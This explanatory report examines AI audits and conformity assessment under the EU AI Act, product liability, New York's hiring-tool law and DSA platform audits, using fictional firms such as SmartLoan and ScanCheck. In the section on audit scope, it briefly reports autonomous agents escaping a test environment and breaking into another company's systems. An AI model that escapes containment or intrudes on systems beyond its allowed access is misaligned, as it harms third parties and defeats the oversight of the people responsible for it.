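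A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. SmartLoan retrains its model every quarter, which could mean four assessments a year. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment. It is less clear whether the exception covers a company that retrains a model itself and then releases it, so SmartLoan would be wise to describe its retraining and its limits in the original documentation.

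### AI inside regulated products

Suppose a company called ScanCheck sells software that looks for tumours in CT scans. Medical device law usually requires a notified body to assess such software. ScanCheck follows the medical device procedure, which includes the AI requirements under the AI Act as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The notified body also assesses the quality management system required by Article 17 of the AI Act. ScanCheck can build this into its existing quality system for medical devices.

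Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the technical AI requirements. A toy maker can't use this option until such standards or specifications exist.

AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product requires third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. For example, a model used only to shorten waiting times by predicting which floor a lift will be called to next isn't a safety component, unless a fault in the model could make the doors close on a passenger.

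Machinery is treated differently because the amendments moved it to Section B of Annex I. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that certain duties under the Act can be limited.

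Existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products may temporarily assess compliance with the AI requirements if their earlier approval covered certain rules on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. According to the regulation's recitals, this interim power lasts 18 months from July 27, 2026, so it ends about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. The article contains only the application deadline. ScanCheck should therefore ask its notified body whether it will be designated in time.

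It can also check what the designation covers. A new annex gives each type of AI system a code, and the notified body for ScanCheck's software would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for image processing. "Agentic AI" comes under a code for emerging technologies.

Notified bodies sometimes apply the same rules differently. Those that assess medical devices had interpreted requirements differently, particularly on quotations, deadlines and recertification. In May 2026 the Commission adopted uniform procedures for them, according to NSF's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026). The differences were procedural and don't show that the bodies reached different conclusions about safety. But they arose in an established field, and notified bodies have much less practice with AI.

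### What an audit can contribute

A voluntary audit and a conformity assessment often cover different things. SmartLoan's auditor may have confirmed that approval rates for women and men differed by no more than five percentage points in 2026. That is useful evidence on bias, but the Act also requires logging, instructions for deployers and effective human oversight. If SmartLoan releases a new model in 2027, the report does not cover it.

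| Existing evidence | What it can support | What the provider still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| PS 861 report | Test results, data checks and evidence of human oversight | Requirements outside the description, and compliance of the current version |
| AIC4 report | Security against attacks on the model | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and audit records | Responsibilities, internal audits and supplier controls under Article 17 | Duties specific to the Act, and the performance of each system |
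| Results from CABCA, the method for continuous audits | Monitoring after release | Requirements that no metric captures |

An audit's underlying records are usually more useful than its certificate or opinion. A notified body can examine the test plan, the data and the failed cases, but it can do little with the sentence "in our opinion, the controls operated effectively".

An accountant could also use Articles 9 to 15 directly as criteria in an ISAE 3000 engagement, but they may not be precise enough. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two careful auditors could easily disagree about what that means for a credit model. They would need a technical standard, or a precise and well-justified target from SmartLoan. Even then, SmartLoan would still have to sign the declaration itself, though it would have a well-founded opinion to put in its file.

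### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

The only harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, adopted it on July 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Official Journal now cites it. The tracker lists October 14 as the date it took legal effect, after the publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the publication on October 19, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

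EN 18286 is for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones. Under the October 2025 draft, which Slovenia's standards institute issued in its own edition, a provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply and sets out a strategy for meeting them. Management adopts a quality policy, assigns responsibilities and supplies competent staff and other resources. The final text may differ in detail.

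The longest parts of the draft follow the system from first design to use. They cover risks, design, testing, data and product documentation, then suppliers, changes, monitoring after release, serious incidents and the correction of failures. Under the draft, SmartLoan would need a procedure for deciding before each retraining whether the change requires a new conformity assessment, and another for reporting serious incidents to the authorities within the legal deadlines. An annex describes how to consult people about effects on their fundamental rights.

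Most of this corresponds to Article 17, which requires written policies and procedures on the same subjects. Some of those procedures implement other articles, such as Article 72 on monitoring after release and Article 73 on serious incidents. Complying with the standard doesn't show that SmartLoan's model meets the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
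| Intended users | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| What the management system aims at | The organisation's own AI policy and objectives, including applicable requirements | Compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers |
| Acceptable risk | The organisation sets the criteria | The provider must address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as the Act requires |
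| Reference in the Official Journal for the AI Act | No | Yes |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, SmartLoan could keep using its model for self-employed applicants, whose default forecast was five percentage points too low, if the company's own tolerance allowed that error. Under EN 18286, it would have to check whether the model still meets Article 15 and matches the accuracy stated in its instructions. If it doesn't, SmartLoan must correct it or take it out of use, whatever its internal tolerance. But neither Article 15 nor EN 18286 sets a maximum error for credit models, so SmartLoan still has considerable freedom in choosing one.

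A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system doesn't have to start again. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and SmartLoan could use this annex to find the gaps in its system. SmartLoan also doesn't need a certificate for EN 18286, because the presumption of conformity depends on following the standard.

The scope of the presumption is slightly uncertain. The European Commission's standardisation request of June 2025 describes a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Article 17. However, the 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for the requirements and obligations in both relevant parts of the Act, one of which contains Article 17. Lawmakers evidently expect standards such as EN 18286 to have this effect. A provider relying on the standard should still read the implementing decision with it, because the Commission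 can cite a standard with restrictions.

EN 18286 is about the provider's organisation, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything", though the announcement also calls the standard one of the first building blocks of a larger set.

### The standards still missing

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the draft standards as under development in July 2026. In October, EN 18286 was the only one finished.

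| Subject | Draft | Main article it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 |

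The numbering of the draft standards has changed during drafting. An earlier sheet from Portail Qualité listed logging, transparency and human oversight in part 1 of prEN 18229, and accuracy and robustness in part 2. An auditor using an older guide could therefore look up the wrong draft.

CEN and CENELEC also plan a report explaining how the standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will contain no requirements and create no presumption of conformity. It may help a provider choose standards, but an auditor can't use it as audit criteria.

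To save time, CEN and CENELEC introduced a temporary measure that lets a draft AI standard skip the final vote if the national bodies approve it in the public consultation. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation are then held for the next version, on which work begins immediately after publication. Providers get a standard sooner, but it may contain faults that experts have already pointed out, and they may soon have to adapt to a revision.

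The way these standards are made has also drawn criticism. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In October, the Commission had proposed changing the whole European standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

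### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments postponed them, mainly because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | The rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for existing product notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
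| August 2, 2028 | The rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

These dates are now fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again. SmartLoan would then have to justify its own methods, and audit evidence would become more useful to it.

Older systems get a long exemption. If SmartLoan lawfully puts its model on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. For products sold in many copies, the date of the first unit counts, so a manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same type and model without a conformity assessment under the Act, as long as the design stays the same.

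A scoring model that a bank buys in 2029 may therefore be legal without a CE marking. In that case, a voluntary audit report could be the only outside evidence about the system. The bank should also ask for the change log, because a significant redesign ends the exemption. Lawyers may well disagree about whether a particular retraining counts as one.

### Audit reports in product liability cases

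Product law also determines who pays when a product harms someone. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and EU countries have until that day to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

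The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone isn't enough for a claim. An applicant whom SmartLoan wrongly rejects would normally have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection.

ScanCheck, the company with the tumour software, is much more exposed to liability. Suppose an auditor tested the software on scans with 1,000 known tumours. The software found 960, which was above the 95% target, so the report was clean. Later the software misses a tumour in a patient with a metal hip implant, and the delay in treatment makes the patient's illness worse.

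The clean report doesn't protect ScanCheck from liability. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court decides for itself whether the product is defective. The auditor only checked whether the software met a target that ScanCheck had chosen. A CE marking doesn't settle the question either, although the court must take relevant safety requirements into account.

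ScanCheck could still use the report as evidence of which version it released, how it tested the software and what warnings it gave doctors. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market, and a dated test of the released version could support this. But that defence fails if the defect comes from a later software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An audit of the 2027 version is therefore little help if an update in 2028 caused the miss.

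Manufacturers can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. An audit report is weak support for it, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect at the time, and one auditor may have missed it.

The same report can also hurt ScanCheck. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Suppose the detailed results show that 50 of the 1,000 tumours were in patients with metal implants, and that the software found only 30 of those (60%), compared with about 98% of the tumours in other patients. The problem was not visible in the overall figure, but the claimant's lawyer can use the breakdown to argue that the software was unsafe for people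 like the claimant. If ScanCheck withholds the results despite the order, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirement could probably count, once that requirement applies to the product. A breach of ISO/IEC 42001 alone wouldn't count, because the standard is voluntary. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. ScanCheck can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and detailed test records would help it more than the auditor's one-sentence opinion.

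ScanCheck can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract, and it can't pass that liability to the auditor. The directive makes manufacturers liable, including component makers, and in some cases importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. It doesn't list auditors as such. Whether ScanCheck or the patient could sue the auditor for careless work depends on national law and, for ScanCheck, on its contract with the auditor.

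## What happened when the law made audits compulsory?

New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. The EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. Both laws have applied long enough for researchers and public authorities to examine the results.

### New York City's hiring law

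New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 5, 2023. It covers tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used.

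The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's output is the only criterion, counts for more than any other, or overrides a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that treats that output as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply and doesn't have to tell anyone.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. If 55% of men and 45% of women score above it, the ratio for women is about 0.82. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations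 of the two.

In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule and is a common warning sign of discrimination. To satisfy the rule, the first tool would have to select 40% of women. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though the employer may be violating laws against discrimination.

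A good ratio is also limited evidence. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.0 and be useless to the employer. The city's rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at the others. The pooled rates are 50% and 48%, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.96. The first company can publish that figure if it contributed data, although its own ratio is 0.6.

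The law leaves much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors must decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can leave out data from certain periods if the published summary discloses this. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners, derives its own criteria for these audits. The choice of groups is also a problem because the law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits to build compliance software, and they discuss both this problem and unreliable data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

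### Compliance in New York

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's position. They had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for published audits and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

Some of the other 373 employers may have broken the law. Others may have used no automated tool, or decided that the law didn't cover theirs. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

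Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. But an employer that gets a poor result has good reason to drop the tool, or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, before publishing anything, so the published audits don't show that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair.

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective audit regime. It didn't clearly define the tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, vendors and employers worked out their own definitions. Auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites these interviews when describing obstacles that algorithm auditors face more generally.

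In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcement, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The cases were only potential because an employer that publishes nothing may have no duty to publish.

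*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the agency received only two complaints and that staff correctly routed only 3 of the Comptroller's 12 test calls. Complaints may be rare partly because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, as the Comptroller notes in an announcement that the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The enforcement agency promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Several law firms and vendors also predicted stronger enforcement in 2026. They may be right, but they have a financial interest in employers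 acting on these predictions.

### The European rules

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates each service by name. The provider must then hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether the provider obeyed the Act. The provider's duties concern illegal content, advertising, minors and recommender systems, among other things. The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, are to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the service, such as harm to public health or civic debate.

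The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance on every duty and give one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the provider complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the provider complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
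- **Negative:** the provider didn't comply.

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach reasonable assurance, the report must explain why. The provider must publish the report within three months and must also publish its response to any recommendations.

The provider must give auditors access to all the data they need, including personal data, and to its IT systems, test environments, staff and premises. For every duty, the auditor has to test the provider's internal controls and analyse whether the provider complied, including with regard to algorithms. But direct tests of an algorithm are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. These tests could include experiments in a simulated environment or deliberate attempts to make the system fail. An auditor who has no doubts can largely rely on documents and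 controls.

The criteria also depend partly on the platform, because the auditor bases them on benchmarks that the platform supplies. According to the regulation's recitals, an auditor who finds that a platform met its own benchmark, but has remarks about that benchmark, should conclude "positive with comments". An easy target can therefore benefit a platform, as it can benefit a company under PS 861.

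### Two rounds of reports

The first reports appeared in late 2024 and the second round about a year later. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, counted the results of both rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
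| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook, Instagram) |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on single duties because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a report covers 80 duties and each has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of having none is 0.94 to the power of 80, or less than 1%, assuming the failures are independent. A reader therefore learns little from a negative overall opinion without checking which duties the platform failed.

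Auditors found concrete faults. In 2025, 43% of the audit reports had a negative conclusion on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to notify people promptly of decisions on content they reported and tell them how to challenge those decisions. Auditors also found missing advertising labels, late replies to complaints and incomplete transparency reports.

Negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have complied better, but the second round also included four new services, and auditors may have changed how they applied the criteria. The percentages for the three conclusions add up to 100, so they leave out the duties on which auditors declined to conclude. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any platform in 2025. It kept the same auditor, so a change of firm can't explain the difference.

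### How auditors interpreted undefined duties

The DSA leaves many terms undefined, such as "frequently" and "without undue delay". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain what these terms require. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, mostly copied the legal text and added definitions from Facebook's management. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation.

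Facebook interpreted handling complaints "without undue delay" as handling them within 72 hours. Its threshold for "frequently" posting clearly illegal content was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers that lenient. Outsiders might not have learned of these benchmarks without the audit reports, so the reports were useful even where the auditor did not question the benchmarks.

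FTI Consulting went further in parts of its audit of X. For example, to check whether X had met its duty to write its terms and conditions in plain language, FTI ran readability tests and disclosed the benchmark.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors assessed the same algorithm-related duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round:

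| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how content is recommended | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence on whether the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show no profiling-based ads to users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in sorting minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Left the platform's ability to determine age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
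| Don't target ads using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers couldn't select such data | Relied partly on contracts that made another party responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted it couldn't verify something, while YouTube received positive conclusions on claims made without statistics. If this pattern is typical, a platform can look worse because its auditor was more candid. But the researchers had only the public versions of the four reports, and the confidential annexes may contain more evidence.

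The tests also had gaps. Blocking the keyword "diabetes" doesn't stop an advertiser from reaching people with diabetes through their interest in glucose meters. And relying on a platform's explanations can mislead an auditor. In a study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

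Holznagel found another example in the duty to offer recommendations that don't use profiling. Campaign groups had complained that this option didn't stay switched on in Facebook and Instagram. EY didn't mention the problem, probably because it hadn't worked out whether the law requires the option to stay on. In its YouTube report, EY stated that it was giving no assurance of any kind about how the platform's algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers.

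Other researchers found the same inconsistency. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that auditors judged all eight platforms in its comparison compliant with the duty on influencers' advertising disclosures, though the auditors seemed to understand that duty differently. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, argues that without clear standards, the value of an audit depends on the firm and its definitions. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all nineteen reports from the first round and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

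### Duties that auditors declined to judge

Some of the largest gaps in the audits were where the Commission was already investigating. In 2024 EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that four of the nineteen services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received no conclusion on systemic risks. In 2025 auditors could not reach a conclusion on the assessment and reduction of systemic risks in 17% to 18% of the reports, and on the general duty to protect minors in 14%.

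The auditors argue that the Commission may have evidence against the platform that they haven't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends withholding a conclusion in many such cases. Albert thinks auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel replies that the DSA contains no exemption for duties under investigation, and that EY itself reported full cooperation from Facebook. The delegated regulation lets auditors withhold a conclusion if they can't reach reasonable assurance, but it also treats certain outside warnings as grounds for reasonable doubt, which makes tests compulsory. Holznagel counts open investigations among those warnings, so on that reading an investigation should lead the auditor to test more.

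FTI Consulting showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion during an investigation. It gave X negative conclusions on systemic risks, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people, which it treated as a safeguard without considering that the policy might create risks.

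X declined to implement these recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. KPMG reports that X then had no negative conclusions on any individual duty, but still received a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The delegated regulation provides for a negative opinion when there is at least one negative conclusion, so it's hard to see how this opinion fits the rules. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion in the same circumstances.

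### What the Commission found later

By late 2026 the Commission had taken action against several of the audited platforms. Most of its findings are preliminary, so the companies can still respond before it makes a final decision.

| Service | Audit result | Later action by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Stripchat | Fully positive in 2025 | Preliminary breach in 2026: risk assessment and weak age checks |
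| Facebook and Instagram | No conclusion on systemic risks in 2024; no overall opinion in 2025 | Preliminary breaches in 2026: children under 13, addictive design and scam advertisements |
| TikTok | No conclusion on systemic risks in 2024 | Preliminary breaches in 2026, including addictive design |
| X | Negative on systemic risks in 2024; conclusions withheld in 2025 | Fine of €120 million in December 2025 over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges |
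| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | Fine of €200 million in 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment |

The audit of Stripchat, a pornography site, comes closest to a clear case of auditors missing a problem. Stripchat was the only platform with a fully positive audit, yet the Commission criticised its risk assessment and its practice of letting visitors simply declare that they were adults, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a blog post from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. However, the audit and the investigation may cover different periods, and Stripchat could still prevail.

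Meta's case is different because its auditor had given no answer. On December 3, 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. An auditor willing to examine the substance could have raised the problem years earlier. The same day, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. EY had skipped several provisions on those subjects in its first Facebook audit.

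The two articles written specifically for recommender systems require platforms to explain their recommendations and offer an option without profiling. In 2025 no auditor gave a negative conclusion on either article, after negative rates of 13% to 25% the year before. A platform can meet both requirements and still have a feed that harms its users, which Articles 34 and 35 cover. In November 2026 the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

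### Why the two laws produced different results

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hiring tools that employers consider covered; sex and race or ethnicity | Platforms that the Commission has named; most of their duties under the DSA |
| Criteria | A fixed formula with no pass mark | Legal duties, many undefined, with the platform's own benchmarks |
| Access | Left largely to the auditor, employer and vendor | Legal right to data, systems, staff and premises |
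| Publication | Summary of results | Full report with redactions, and the platform's response |
| Enforcement | City agency; fines of up to $1,500 per violation | Commission; fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The most plausible reason for the difference in published audits is who decides which organisations the law covers. The Commission named 25 services that needed an audit for 2024–2025. By December 2025, 23 had published one, and anyone could see that the other two, Temu and XNXX, had not. New York has no such list, so when an employer hasn't published an audit, outsiders can't tell whether the law required one. This also means that the Commission's publication rate of 92% and New York's rate of under 5% aren't directly comparable.

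Different criteria probably explain much of the difference in the audits' content. New York's formula gives figures that readers can compare, but it covers only a small part of what can go wrong in hiring. The European audits cover far more, but when their results differ, a reader often can't tell whether the platforms behaved differently or the auditors interpreted the law differently. Wide access didn't solve this problem. EY had the legal right to test Facebook's algorithms but had agreed not to interpret the law it would be testing them against.

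Neither record shows how much the audits changed outcomes for people. To measure that in New York, researchers would need selection rates from before the law and from employers that published nothing. In Europe, every designated platform has to be audited, so there is no comparable unaudited group. The laws also differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of any one difference, such as higher fines.

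Still, the risk of being caught was clearly higher under the DSA than in New York. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA, and 15 had led to investigations, according to KPMG. It could pursue a platform even if the auditor had not reported a problem. New York's agency found one case of non-compliance in its review of 32 companies, so an employer that skipped the audit faced little risk of being caught.

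## Why can a system pass an audit and still cause harm?

Even a careful auditor can pass a system that later harms people. The audit criteria may not cover the harm, or the harm may come from something outside the audit's scope. The auditor may also lack the access, skill or independence to find and report a fault.

### Criteria that miss the harm

The fictional lender SmartLoan's model could meet its limit on how far men's and women's approval rates may differ, but still wrongly reject most applicants who receive a disability pension. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be complete, but this requirement helps only if the auditor thinks of disability.

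Auditors who choose the criteria themselves also struggle. Sewandono (2023), in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed AI auditors at an accountancy firm in the Netherlands. The auditors had no rules specific to AI, so they compiled questions for each client from several frameworks, but found it hard to combine the questions and tell which were relevant. Their clients mainly wanted audits to manage their reputation and stakeholder relations, which gives a client little reason to ask for criteria that could embarrass it. These interviews cover one firm, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, still list a lack of standard tools and metrics among the obstacles to AI audits.

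Stricter criteria can have the same fault. New York's exact formula for hiring tools, for example, leaves out age and disability. Sewandono suggests asking the people affected which topics matter, a method he adapted from sustainability reporting. In a mock audit of Public Eye, Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, this method produced a short list of questions on privacy, transparency and fairness. At SmartLoan, the people affected could have brought up disability, though someone would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

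### Harm outside the scope

Some failures occur only when the parts of a system work together. Suppose SmartLoan's payslip reader is 99% accurate, which meets its target, but its typical error is to read a yearly income as a monthly one. The credit model passes its own test, which uses correct incomes. Together, the two approve loans that people can't repay. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing whole AI systems, found that many of the audits relied on existing evaluation tools to gather evidence about single components.

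A company can also narrow an audit's scope by agreement. In 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An ordinary audit of OpenAI's released products might not have covered the agents, because the incident began in a test.

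Every audit needs a defined scope, and a narrow one can be sensible. A bank that only wants to know whether SmartLoan protects its data doesn't need an opinion on advertising. A narrow audit becomes dangerous when someone uses the report to answer a question the auditor never examined.

### Controls without outcomes

An auditor can confirm that staff followed every procedure without finding out what happened to the people affected. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed the field and catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. In a passage quoted by The Nexus' *Algorithmic Justice League audits the auditors*, the paper reports that 65% of auditors thought it important to analyse real-world harm, and 41% thought it important to include people who might be directly harmed. Few auditors did either in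 practice.

More recent work suggests that the gap remains. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that few methods of evaluating AI examined both how an organisation built a system and what the system produced, and that most lacked evidence that they worked. Their framework covers process and outcomes, but they acknowledge that they assume, rather than show, that better processes lead to better systems. Testing that assumption would take long studies in several fields.

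Still, auditors can't just examine outcomes instead of controls. It may take two years to learn whether a SmartLoan borrower will default, and a rare failure may not occur during the audit period. By the time the outcome is clear, the harm has happened. Auditors can examine controls before then, along with any outcomes already available, such as complaints and rejections that staff later reversed.

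### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects from an audit and what the auditor delivers. A clean opinion states that a company's accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. Many people take it to mean that the company is honest and in good health, but a company close to bankruptcy can still publish accurate accounts.

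In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap into three parts. Suppose an applicant reads on SmartLoan's website that an independent auditor has checked its AI, and concludes that she'll get a fair decision. She could be wrong for any of these reasons:

- **Deficient performance.** The standard required a test of approval rates, and the auditor skipped it.
- **Deficient standards.** The auditor did everything the standard required, but it required no such test, although the public could reasonably expect one.
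- **Unreasonable expectations.** The applicant expects a guarantee that the model will score her own application correctly, which no auditor could give.

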